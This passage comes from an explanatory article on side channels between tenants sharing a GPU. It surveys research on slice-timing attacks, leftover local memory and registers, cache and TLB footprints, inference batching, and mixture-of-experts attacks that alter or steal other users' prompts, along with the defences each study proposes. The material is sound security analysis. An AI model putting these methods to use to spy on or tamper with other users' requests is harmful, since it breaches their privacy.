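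| Different in training recordings and attack | 67.7% |
| Worst case: one copy in training, three in attack | 50.2% |

The mean over all nine combinations with background load was 73.7%. Three copies hurt the attack no more than one, as long as the classifier had been trained on recordings with three. The attack suffers when the load differs from the one the attacker prepared for. Busy neighbours are still not reliable protection for a tenant, because even the worst result is about ten times better than guessing. Kim and colleagues also point out that ordinary users can often see how busy a GPU is, which would help an attacker prepare.

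The limited set of candidates probably exaggerates the attack's success more than the quiet laboratory does. The classifier always picks one of the 20 models or 200 websites it was trained on. If Ana trains a network of her own design, the classifier will still name one of the 20, and the experiment doesn't show whether Ben could tell that the answer is wrong. The 94% figure therefore overstates the risk to a company that wants to protect a new design.

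Kim and colleagues ran their attack on their own machines, not on a commercial cloud. They assumed the attacker could already run ordinary programs on the victim's GPU and didn't examine how he would get that access. They concluded that the attack doesn't work in practice from inside a web page. They expect it to work on AMD and Intel GPUs, which switch between programs in a similar way, but they tested only NVIDIA's.

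All the AI jobs in their study were training runs, whereas a customer of a language-model service usually runs inference. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the measurement to a language model on a data-centre GPU in the laboratory. The measurement distinguished two known settings with 94.2% balanced accuracy, an advantage of 0.88, but it made the victim about three times slower, which a customer might well notice.

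### Earlier leaks through performance counters

Before anyone measured slices in this way, attackers used a more direct tool, the GPU's event counters. These count events such as cache misses and memory reads so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. A program could read only the counts for its own kernels, but its count of cache misses rose when a neighbour pushed the program's data out of a cache.

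Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, used these performance counters to identify which of 200 websites was open, with a precision of 93%. They got about 90% from a simpler source, a function that reports how much GPU memory is free. Each page needs a different series of memory allocations, so free memory rises and falls in a recognisable pattern. The same function revealed when a user typed each character of a password, because the browser redrew the text box at every keystroke. Most of the measured intervals between keystrokes were within 4 milliseconds of the true value.

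In the test closest to AI services, the victim trained a small benchmark network, and the attacker inferred the size of its input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536 neurons, with 88.6% precision. The attacker and victim ran at the same time on the same processors, as MPS allows.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues thought it impractical to stop programs from competing for the hardware, and proposed making the measurements available to programs less exact instead. When they rounded the memory function's output to multiples of 8 megabytes, the precision of identifying 50 websites fell to about 7%. Limiting how often a program could call the function, on its own, still left a precision of 40%.

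Naghibijouybari and colleagues understood that NVIDIA planned to respond with a patch that would let administrators block ordinary programs from reading the counters. According to Kim and colleagues, NVIDIA did restrict the counters to privileged users.

However, the restriction was part of the driver, and a tenant with a virtual machine may control the driver inside it. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and cloud companies run several on one real machine.) Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wei and colleagues, *Leaky DNN*, in which the attacker's virtual machine used an older driver without the restriction. The attacker could then read the counters, and time-slicing allowed frequent readings between the victim's turns. From these readings, Wei and colleagues inferred design details of three kinds of neural network that were training in another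 virtual machine on the same GPU. Such a restriction protects tenants only if the cloud company enforces it outside the tenants' machines.

The 2018 paper also contains an early description of the later attack: when two programs alternate on a GPU, one can find out how long the other's kernel ran by timing its own work. Naghibijouybari and colleagues based their attacks on the counters and the memory function instead. When NVIDIA restricted the counters, it didn't change how programs alternate on the GPU.

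### NVIDIA's reply and the proposed remedies

Kim and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but replied that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance. It advised customers with strict privacy needs to keep untrusted programs off their GPU, and recommended two features of its recent server GPUs for this purpose. Multi-Instance GPU divides the chip into hardware partitions, and Confidential Compute is meant to protect a customer's data even from the machine's operator.

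NVIDIA in effect advises against taking turns with people you don't trust. That is reasonable for a bank that rents server GPUs, but it doesn't help the owner of a card like the three in the study, which lack these features.

Kim and colleagues suggest several remedies but didn't measure how well each works. The simplest is to restrict the functions programs use for timing, or make them less precise. This repeats the 2018 approach, and Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may find another clock. Blocking every clock would be harder than blocking the counters, because many legitimate programs need to measure time.

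Another possible defence is to detect the attacker. Existing detectors watch for unusual numbers of cache misses and similar events, but this method causes few of them. However, the attacker has to run the same nearly empty job repeatedly, which few legitimate programs do, so a new kind of detector might recognise that pattern.

The operator could also change the upper limit on slice length from time to time, so that an attacker who had prepared for one limit would get poor measurements until he adjusted. NVIDIA's software for cars already offers three limits. On ordinary GPUs, however, a program can change the length of its own slice without special permission, as Khodabandehlou and colleagues point out. They used this to shorten the slices of training jobs so that urgent requests got through faster, but a hostile tenant could use it to lengthen his own slice. They say their system doesn't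 protect against such a tenant.

In theory, the most promising suggestion is to make all slices equally long. If Ana's turn always lasted 2 milliseconds, even if she needed less time, Ben would measure the same pause every time.

### Do Kubernetes replicas give equal slices?

Kim and colleagues propose to get equal slices from Kubernetes, a widely used system that distributes programs over a company's machines. With NVIDIA's extension, an administrator can declare that one GPU counts as, say, four replicas, which Kubernetes then assigns to pods (small groups of programs that run together). Kim and colleagues assume that each replica stands for a slice of fixed length, so pods with equal numbers of replicas would get equal slices.

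According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a pod that requests more than one replica isn't guaranteed a proportional amount of computing power. The request only gives it access to a GPU shared with other pods. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* likewise describes the sharing as best-effort. A replica therefore only lets a pod join the run list, where the GPU takes turns among pods as it does among any other programs.

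In *GPU Time-Slicing*, a page about its Run:ai software for managing GPUs, NVIDIA writes that time-slicing splits running time evenly between workloads. This and the earlier NVIDIA description can both be right. If Ana and Ben always have work waiting, each uses full slices and gets half of the time. When Ana pauses, her turn ends and Ben gets the rest, so the split is no longer even during the pauses he wants to observe.

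NVIDIA states that replicas have no memory isolation either, and no fault isolation, which would keep one pod's crash from affecting the others. AWS explains that a pod can take up memory that another pod needs, and the other may then fail. A company may accept these limits to get better use of a GPU shared among its own teams, but replicas are a poor basis for sharing between competitors.

### Which scheduler comes closest to TDM?

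NVIDIA's software for virtual machines offers something more like fixed slots. It lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU as if each had its own, called a vGPU. The GPU works for one virtual machine at a time, and the administrator can choose among three schedulers. NVIDIA's *Scheduling Policies* gives their rules, which are easiest to compare if Ana and Ben have one virtual machine each and Ben always has work waiting.

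The default best-effort scheduler skips idle machines, so Ben gets half of the GPU's time while Ana is busy and all of it while she is idle. This is work-conserving round robin again, so there is no reason to expect it to hide more than ordinary time-slicing does.

The equal-share scheduler gives every running machine an equal share of GPU time, whatever its load. While Ana's machine is on, Ben gets half the time, even if her machine is idle. When she shuts it down, he gets the whole GPU. He can no longer follow her work from his share, but he can still tell when her machine starts and stops. That reveals very little about a customer who leaves a server on all year, but more about one who starts a machine for each job.

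The fixed-share scheduler reserves a set fraction of the GPU for each machine, even when the others are idle. Ben gets half of the GPU whatever Ana does, and any time she doesn't use in her half stays empty. This is the closest to TDM of the options described here. NVIDIA recommends fixed share to customers who need a predictable minimum of computing power. Fixed share should also leak less, since predictable computing power and low leakage both require that Ben's share not depend on Ana.

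But a constant share is a weaker guarantee than a constant slot. With equal and fixed share, the administrator can set the length of a slice, but a virtual machine may run past the end of it. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* describes how the scheduler keeps a running total of this overshoot and gradually compensates for it. The administrator can spread the compensation over a longer period, which makes the timing less strict.

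Suppose Ana's work runs 0.3 milliseconds past the end of her slice, so Ben's turn starts 0.3 milliseconds late. The scheduler makes up for this later, so over a longer period each gets the right share. But Ben can observe the late start, and whether it happens may depend on what Ana was running. If it does, correct average shares are not enough for noninterference.

It is still unclear how much an attacker could learn from such overshoots. Kim and colleagues tested the default scheduler and MPS, but none of the vGPU schedulers. Fixed share should remove the large differences in slice length that their classifier relied on. Whether the remaining small differences could identify a model depends on how often and how far slices overshoot, and on whether the overshoots differ between models.

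## What does one tenant leave on the chip for the next?

Even if every turn on a GPU began and ended exactly on time, Ben could still learn about Ana from what her work leaves on the chip. Residual state is anything one tenant's work leaves in the hardware that the next tenant can read or detect. On analogue telephone lines, a mild form of it called crosstalk faded during a gap between slots, but a GPU's memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them.

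Some residual state is readable. If Ana's numbers are still in memory, Ben's program can copy them. Vendors treat this as a bug and fix it, although some fixes have taken years. In other cases Ana's work leaves only a footprint. Ben can't read her data, but he can find out how much of his own data her work pushed out of a cache. Caches replace old data with new by design, so footprints are harder to remove.

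### LeftoverLocals

Each processor on a GPU has a small working space, called local memory, where a kernel keeps numbers it needs repeatedly. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes GPUs on which local memory kept its contents after a kernel ended. The next kernel could read those contents, even if it belonged to a different user or ran in a different container (a package that separates a program from others on the same machine). Trail of Bits observed the leak on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google found it on some Imagination devices.

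On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a powerful consumer graphics card, a program could read about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a kernel, which is all the card's local memory (64 kilobytes in each of 84 processors). When another user ran a language model with 7 billion parameters, the leak added up to about 181 megabytes per query.

This was too little to copy the model, since many of its layers work with hundreds of megabytes, but it was enough to reconstruct the reply. For each token, the model's last layer starts from a list of numbers that is only about 4 kilobytes, so it fits in local memory. The layer's weights are about 128 megabytes, but anyone can download them if the model is public. An eavesdropper who has the list and the weights can repeat the last calculation and get the same token.

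Trail of Bits didn't publish an error rate, but judged the stolen text more than sufficient to reveal the reply. Some tokens were repeated or missing, and occasionally a similar word replaced the right one, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned Google and Amazon. This leak exposes far more content than the scraps of speech that leak through a misaligned telephone receiver.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The victim used a public model, and Trail of Bits had replaced one routine in the victim's software, llama.cpp, with a more standard one that kept the whole list in local memory. They say a more complex method would work with the original routine. The attacker also had to run a program on the same GPU while the victim was using it, though this took no special permission.

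Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, as well as on Windows and Mac desktops. They thought large cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that exposed customers to it, but had no conclusive evidence.

If time slots are to separate tenants, the system has to finish overwriting local memory with zeros before the next tenant's slot begins. One driver for AMD cards cleared the memory with a separate kernel and was still vulnerable, because a third program's kernel could run between the victim's kernel and the clearing one. Trail of Bits concluded that the GPU has to compute and clear the memory as one indivisible operation.

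Programmers can also add the clearing to their own kernels, but most AI programs call kernels from libraries written by others. A compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, may also delete the clearing instructions because nothing later in the kernel uses the zeros.

### What the vendors fixed

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found only zeros in local memory on those from NVIDIA and Intel. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, also recorded no sign of the problem on NVIDIA devices, and NVIDIA confirmed that its products were not affected.

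Researchers had previously found NVIDIA GPUs leaking several kinds of memory, including local memory. In *LeftoverLocals*, the academic version of the report, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) suspect that this is partly why the newer tests found no leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, since the company may have learned from its earlier mistakes.

The other vendors' responses varied:

- Apple confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contain fixes. A MacBook Air with the older M2 chip was still vulnerable in January 2024, while an older iPad no longer was. Apple had not told Trail of Bits which devices it had patched.
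- Qualcomm released new firmware that month, but only for some of its devices.
- Imagination had included a fix in the driver software it gave its customers in December 2023.
- AMD was still working on a remedy when the report came out, and began to release one in May 2024.

AMD's remedy makes the GPU behave more like a TDM line. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that prevents programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears its registers between programs. Registers hold the numbers a processor is currently working on. AMD offers this mode as its answer to the leak from local memory, but it mentions clearing only the registers.

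The mode is off until an administrator switches it on, so a tenant on an AMD GPU can't assume that an up-to-date driver has closed the leak. AMD expects the mode to reduce performance, mainly because programs can no longer run side by side and to a lesser extent because of the clearing, but it gives no figures.

### Registers

A GPU can leave data in its registers even if its local memory has been cleared. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found that GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm could start a new kernel with values from an earlier one still in the registers. They used these values to recover pixels from another program's graphics, intermediate results of image-recognition networks, and the output of language models.

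On NVIDIA's GPUs, Pustelnik and his co-authors could recover only values that the earlier program had just written to memory. The Apple and Qualcomm GPUs leaked more because they didn't clear registers at all. On all three, the attacker needed to know a good deal about the victim's program to interpret the values, and usually needed a copy of the victim's model. The GPU's scheduler made the attack harder still, because attackers can't easily control which program's leftover values they get.

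AMD also considers its own products affected. In its bulletin *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, it offers the same optional mode as for LeftoverLocals. AMD revised the bulletin in February 2026 to add fixes for more products, and the mode was still off by default.

Clearing can also fail between virtual machines. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that firmware on some of its GPUs did not properly clean up registers that several virtual machines shared. An attacker needed administrator rights in one of the virtual machines to exploit the flaw, but cloud customers usually have those rights in their own. AMD rated the flaw's severity 4.6 out of 10 and didn't specify what the registers contained. It had released the fix for three of its data-centre accelerators in June 2025.

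### Main memory

Main GPU memory holds the model's weights and the KV cache, so data left there could include a customer's whole conversation in processed form. Operating systems have long cleared ordinary computer memory before giving it to another program. On GPUs, the driver is supposed to do this, and several drivers have done it incompletely.

AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, reports that AMD's Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear main memory, so a malicious program could read what an earlier one had left. Linux has included a fix since version 6.10. AMD didn't believe the flaw affected products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing.

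Debian's *CVE-2026-46229* describes a related gap in the Linux driver for computing on AMD GPUs. The driver wiped memory when a program gave it back, but not before handing it out. New buffers could therefore contain remnants of page tables, the lists the GPU uses to find data in memory. The remnants caused crashes when several GPUs tried to exchange data.

TuxCare's *CVE-2026-46229* (2026), an entry from a company that supplies Linux security patches, rates the flaw as having no effect on confidentiality, so it does not demonstrate data theft. But the flaw shows why one wipe may not be enough. Several pieces of software use the memory in turn, including the driver itself, and a wiping rule that covers customers' programs can miss the rest.

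Old data left in the address tables themselves could do more harm. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-53374* (2026) describes a table for AMD GPUs that Linux created without zeroing. The GPU could treat the old contents as valid entries and use the wrong addresses. TuxCare rates the possible effect on confidentiality as high.

These records all concern AMD, but that is weak evidence that its competitors do better, because AMD's Linux drivers are open source. Outsiders can inspect them, and every correction is public.

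### A footprint in the cache

Overwriting a tenant's data with zeros doesn't hide how much of a cache the tenant used. Suppose Ben fills part of a cache with his own data and then waits for Ana to take her turn. The more of the cache she uses, the more of his data she displaces. When he comes back, he can check what is missing. He never sees her data, so it doesn't matter whether she leaves real numbers or zeros behind.

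Ben can do this only with caches that keep their contents when the GPU changes programs. In *Invalidate+Compare*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested five NVIDIA GPUs, three for home computers and two for servers. At each change, the GPU flushed the small first-level (L1) caches inside its processors but not the much larger second-level (L2) cache that all processors share.

An attacker usually finds out which data are missing from a cache by timing fetches, because data take longer to arrive from main memory. On a GPU, the attacker counts this time in clock cycles, but the clock speed varies, from 210 to 2,100 megahertz on an RTX 3080. At top speed, a fetch from the L2 cache takes about 530 cycles, about as many as a fetch from main memory takes at around 550 megahertz. The cycle count alone therefore may not show whether the data were in the cache.

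Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem with a method that needs no clock. They used a cache-management instruction and could tell from the values they read afterwards whether the victim had displaced their data. A vendor therefore can't stop the method by making clocks less precise.

A time slice is long enough for a program drawing a web page to touch nearly every part of the L2 cache. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how much of their own data was missing from each part afterward, on a scale from 0 to 7. They recorded these levels over many turns and trained a classifier on them, as Kim and colleagues later did with slice lengths.

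They tried this on three home cards, with the attacker's program running as an ordinary user on the victim's own computer. In the first test, the classifier had to name which of 50 popular websites the victim had opened in Chrome:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2% |
| New recordings from the same card | 98.4% to 99.0% |
| Trained on one computer, tested on another with the same model of card | 97.7% |
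| Tested a week after training, when many pages had changed | 82.4% |

As in the slice-length experiments, the classifier only had to choose from a fixed list.

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues tried to identify what a user typed on an on-screen keyboard. When the user presses a key, the computer redraws only that part of the screen, which leaves a slightly different footprint for each key. The team identified single letters with an accuracy of 98.1% on the best card and 67.7% on the worst, compared with 3.8% for guessing. They had watched only part of the cache on the worst card, which probably explains the lower accuracy.

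Accuracy fell with digits included, and the attack didn't recover any of four common passwords in full on any card. But it got about two thirds of the keystrokes right, which would make a password much easier to guess. The attack also works well only if the keyboard occupies the same area of GPU memory as it did when the attacker prepared.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings.

### Translation caches and virtual machines

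On a rented server, Ana and Ben would have separate virtual machines. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang found that this separation doesn't rule out such attacks.

They targeted the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). A program refers to its data by virtual addresses, which the GPU has to translate into physical locations in memory. Looking up a translation in the page tables is slow, so the GPU caches recent ones in the TLB. Ben can fill the TLB with his translations and later see how many Ana's work has displaced.

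Jin and colleagues explain that the translation cache suits an attacker better than the L2 cache because each entry covers far more memory, so it fills up more slowly. In a turn of a millisecond or more, a program can run so much data through the L2 cache that little detail survives. They also found that a program under NVIDIA's vGPU software always used the same virtual addresses, which made its footprint more regular.

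The researchers tested an NVIDIA A10, a GPU that cloud companies often share among customers, on their own server. Each virtual machine had its own 8 gigabytes of main memory, and the GPU ran one virtual machine's work at a time under the default best-effort scheduler. A turn usually lasted about 2 milliseconds, and the attacker needed only about 0.1 milliseconds of his own turn to take a measurement and prepare the next one.

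The attacker trained a classifier in one virtual machine on visits to 100 websites, then used it on a victim browsing in another. The classifier named the right site 91% of the time on average, compared with 1% for guessing. It recognised 44 of the sites on every visit, but recognised two of them on fewer than half of visits.

In another experiment, the victim played the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, and the footprint showed whether the player was moving or standing still. The attacker, playing in the same game, moved his own character near the victim's possible hiding places. He could then tell from the footprint which of six hiding places the victim had chosen on each of four maps. Four successes are too few for a reliable error rate, but the differences in the measurements were large.

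Jin and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had a virtual machine on the victim's GPU. Activity from other tenants would make the footprint harder to read, but they expect fairly little of it in clouds because so few customers share each GPU. They recorded some sample measurements on commercial platforms to support this.

They didn't test the fixed-share scheduler, which is the closest to TDM. But that scheduler controls only how much time each machine gets. As long as the translation cache keeps its contents between turns, a strict timetable can't hide the footprint, and might help the attacker by making turns more predictable.

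NVIDIA examined the findings and decided in March 2025 that the issue was not a bug. It also said it would improve the isolation of translation caches in newer GPUs.

Neither experiment involved a language model. Jin and colleagues mention a 2023 study that used the same kind of cache to tell six machine-learning frameworks apart, on a GPU whose tenants ran at the same time. If a model reads all its weights for every token, most of its footprint will be the same whatever the customer writes, so the footprint would probably reveal more about which model is running and how long the text is than about the words.

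### Can the GPU wipe away a footprint?

The direct solution is to empty the caches every time the tenant changes. Zhang and colleagues expect little slowdown from emptying the L2 cache, because tenants change only about once a millisecond. Jin and colleagues expect a significant slowdown from emptying the translation cache and doubt that cloud companies would accept it. Neither group measured the slowdown.

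The two expectations are compatible. If Ana's turn replaces most of the L2 cache anyway, Ben loses little when the GPU empties it. Address translations survive a turn more often, so he would lose more if the GPU had to look them all up again. Cache entries that survive between turns are useful to a returning tenant, but also to a spy.

Emptying a cache takes time too, and how long it takes can depend on what Ana did. The L2 cache holds some data that the GPU has changed but not yet copied to main memory, and the GPU has to copy this data before it empties the cache. Ben can learn something about Ana's work from how long the emptying takes, unless the GPU hides the difference by padding, which means waiting until a fixed time.

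Jin and colleagues mention two designs for future hardware. One gives each tenant a separate part of the translation cache, and the other fills the cache partly at random, so that the footprint no longer reflects the victim's work. For existing GPUs, they suggest that worried tenants make random memory accesses to blur their footprint, or watch for an unusual number of missing translations, which could indicate an attack. Both measures add work on a GPU the tenant is paying for, and Jin and colleagues don't report testing either.

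### What would have to be reset

A GPU has many things to restore between slots, whereas a line between two telephone exchanges has only its voltage. Tests and vendors' bulletins cover some of these things better than others. Clock speed is one of them, because a GPU still running faster or slower after Ana's job would change how long Ben's takes.

| State | Cleared between tenants | Left behind or unclear |
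|---|---|---|
| Registers | AMD: only if an administrator turns on the optional mode (AMD) | Leftovers on Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm GPUs in 2024 (Pustelnik and colleagues); unclear whether these vendors have since fixed them |
| Local memory | NVIDIA and Intel: only zeros in tests; Apple: A17 and M3 chips; Qualcomm: some devices (Trail of Bits); AMD: optional mode (AMD) | Apple's M2 in January 2024; unclear for many older phones, tablets and laptops |
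| L1 caches | NVIDIA: flushed at every change of program (Zhang and colleagues) | Unclear for other vendors |
| L2 cache | No clearing found | NVIDIA: keeps its contents (Zhang and colleagues); unclear for other vendors |
| Translation caches | No clearing found | NVIDIA A10: keep their contents between virtual machines (Jin and colleagues); unclear how newer GPUs will isolate them |
| Main memory | AMD on Linux: since version 6.10 (AMD), with a further fix disclosed in 2026 (Debian) | Unclear for NVIDIA, whose main memory none of these studies tested for leftovers |
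| Clock speed | No reset found | Varies tenfold on an RTX 3080 (Zhang and colleagues); unclear how much of one tenant's effect lasts into the next turn |

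## Do inference servers give each customer a slot?

Most customers of a hosted language model send text to a provider, whose inference server runs one copy of the model for all of them. The server is the only program on the GPU, so the GPU doesn't switch between customers and has no gap between them in which to clear its memory.

Inference servers process requests in batches, usually from many customers, instead of giving each customer a slot. In each step, the server picks a batch, runs the requests through the model together and sends out the new tokens. Providers do this because a GPU can serve far more customers in batches than one at a time.

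Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of ten inference servers and found that all of them work in steps and by default admit new requests in order of arrival. A token budget limits the work in each step. In vLLM, a widely used open-source server, the default is between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, depending on memory. If any work is waiting when a step ends, the next step starts immediately.

### Three customers in three steps

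Suppose the budget is 2,048 tokens. Ben and a third customer, Carla, are receiving replies when Ana sends a 3,000-token prompt. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the server first schedules the replies under way, then fills the rest of the budget with waiting prompts. If a prompt doesn't fit, the server splits it and continues with the rest in the next step.

| Step | Ben | Carla | Ana | Tokens processed | Duration |
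|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 token of his reply | 1 token of her reply | Prompt arrives | 2 | 20 ms |
| 2 | 1 token | 1 token | First 2,046 tokens of her prompt | 2,048 | 156 ms |
| 3 | 1 token | 1 token | Last 954 tokens of her prompt | 956 | 84 ms |

Sun and Xiao measured the 156-millisecond full step on a data-centre GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model. The other two durations are rough figures that fit their measurements.

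Ben still gets one token per step, but the steps now vary in length. His tokens usually arrive every 20 milliseconds. Now one takes 156 milliseconds and the next takes 84, which is 200 milliseconds longer than usual for the two combined. If he knows that the server needs about 0.067 milliseconds per prompt token, he can work out that somebody has just sent about 3,000 tokens. He can do this even though he and Ana have no text in common and his reply contains nothing of hers.

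Unlike an E1 frame, a step lasts as long as its contents require, and no part of it belongs to a particular customer.

The size of the budget affects how Ben's delay is divided up more than how long it is in total. With a budget of 8,192 tokens, Ana's whole prompt fits into one step and Ben sees one long gap. With 768, the default in one of the ten servers, he sees several short ones. vLLM recommends small budgets to operators who want replies to arrive smoothly, and large ones to those who want new prompts answered sooner. SGLang, another popular open-source server, processes prompts and replies in separate steps, so Ben would get no tokens while it worked on Ana's prompt.

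Ben's reply can also start late if his prompt arrives just after Ana's, because the server handles prompts in the order they arrive. If active conversations fill the memory reserved for the KV cache, vLLM interrupts some of them and recomputes their caches later. A customer whose reply stops for this reason learns that the server is very full.

On a busy server, Ben mostly observes many customers' requests mixed together. When Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic at half of one server's capacity, the median number of requests in progress was between 39 and 53. A cached prompt saves enough time to produce a large signal, but *CacheSolidarity* (2026), a study of shared prompt caches, found that delays from batching and queueing hid that saving at high load. A small server shared by three competing clients would have far fewer requests to hide each client's activity.

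### Why a reply depends on how busy the server is

Even if the server sent every token at a fixed time, rounding could make the tokens themselves depend on the other customers. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

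Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's processors finish is rarely why replies vary, though it is a common explanation. A server that processes exactly the same batch twice normally gets exactly the same numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) confirmed this in tests with fixed hardware, software and settings.

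The size of the batch changes. With many requests, the GPU can keep all its processors busy by giving each one complete sums to calculate. With few requests, that would leave some processors idle, so the GPU splits each sum among several of them and adds up the parts. This changes the series of roundings applied to Ben's numbers.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the server set to choose the most likely token every time, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

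Other measurements suggest that most short answers stay the same when batch size or server load changes. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts in a batch of 50, and found that the model chose a different token for 1.0% of them. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

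Thinking Machines Lab stresses that the server isn't leaking information across the batch, because a reply depends on how many other requests share the batch and not on what they contain. This is reassuring for Ana's text, but if her activity is secret, it is still a leak under noninterference, because the batch size depends on whether she is there. Ben would probably learn less from this leak than from his delays. Neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* found that prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens gave the same numbers at every batch size it tried.

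### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab built such kernels by making them always divide a given sum the same way. To combine 1,000 stored entries, an ordinary kernel might use four parts of 250 when the GPU has idle processors and one part when it doesn't. The batch-invariant kernel always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were the same.

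A server that uses batch-invariant kernels also has to fix in advance which one it uses for each operation. Xin and colleagues point out that servers keep several kernels for the same operation and choose among them by the number of tokens in the batch. Two of these kernels may round differently even if each is batch-invariant.

Both large open-source servers adopted the idea, but as an option:

- SGLang added a deterministic mode in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the organisation behind the server, reports an average slowdown of 34% with its two faster attention kernels. It recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.
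- vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that is still in beta and that the operator has to switch on. It gives debugging, training and consistent testing as reasons to use it, and doesn't mention privacy.

The slowdown can be much larger than the 34% LMSYS measured with a small model on one GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over four GPUs and found that SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Their own design, which keeps the faster kernels and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long when they tuned it for each level of load. The Chinese company DeepSeek also built batch-invariant kernels for its latest series of models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the loss of speed as minimal.

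The overhead of closing this channel is falling, and it is probably now low enough that a provider could close it for a text model. For image generators, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no equivalent method that anyone had evaluated.

Batch-invariant kernels keep other customers' requests from changing Ben's results, but they don't prevent the delays those requests cause. In the example with three customers, his reply would contain the same words whether or not Ana sent her prompt, but two of his tokens would still arrive late if she did.

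### When customers compete for experts

In some models, the content of one customer's request can affect another's. Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design. A layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, which saves computation.

Some versions limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch, so that popular experts don't hold up the rest. If there are N tokens in the batch, n experts, and k experts per token, an even distribution would give each expert kN/n tokens. The designer multiplies this by a safety factor C to get the limit:

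capacity = C · kN/n.

Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it. Ana's tokens can therefore take places that Ben's would have had, and his reply changes.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona demonstrated this in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) with Mixtral, an open model that has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. They put eight short prompts in a batch, 96 tokens in all, and set the limit at 38 tokens (C = 1.6). One prompt asked for 1 + 1, and they changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1 by choosing the other seven prompts.

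Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was artificial. The attacker controlled all the other prompts in the batch and put the victim's last. The attack failed when the limit was at least half the batch. It also failed on the standard version of Mixtral, which has no limit; the researchers had added one for the experiment. Shuffling the batch also stopped the attack, although they don't regard that as a guarantee.

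An attacker may be able to disturb another customer's reply without learning anything from it, but *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that information can also flow from the victim to the attacker. The attack used expert choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch. Whether an expert picked the attacker's tokens therefore depended partly on the victim's tokens, and this affected the output the attacker received. The attack recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 characters in a set of 1,000 secret words.

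This attack leaked content, but the conditions favoured the attacker even more than in the first study. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, which they had changed to use expert choice. The secrets were common English words of at most 11 characters. The attacker had a copy of the model, decided the order of the batch, and could have the same secret processed repeatedly alongside their own text.

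The attack also becomes much harder as the model gets more layers, because the attacker has to work out which experts a token has passed through. Two layers of eight experts allow up to 2¹⁶ (65,536) possibilities, and 32 such layers would allow up to 2²⁵⁶, far too many to try. Yona and colleagues expect that better methods could reduce the work, but call the attack infeasible against real systems at present.

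Some evidence suggests that popular servers don't have the underlying weakness. vLLM lists several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as having passed its batch-invariance tests. They could hardly have passed if full experts rejected tokens, because replies would then have changed with the batch. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, recommends routing without capacity limits because it removes the dependence between examples in a batch. But a customer of a closed service usually can't find out how the model assigns tokens to experts.

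New ways of saving computation could bring the dependence back. *XShare* (2026) proposes choosing one set of experts for the whole batch and making each token pick from that set. This cut the number of active experts by up to 30% and raised output speed by up to 13%, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Engineers who measure speed and accuracy would have good reason to adopt it, but the experts available to Ben would again depend on what Ana had written.

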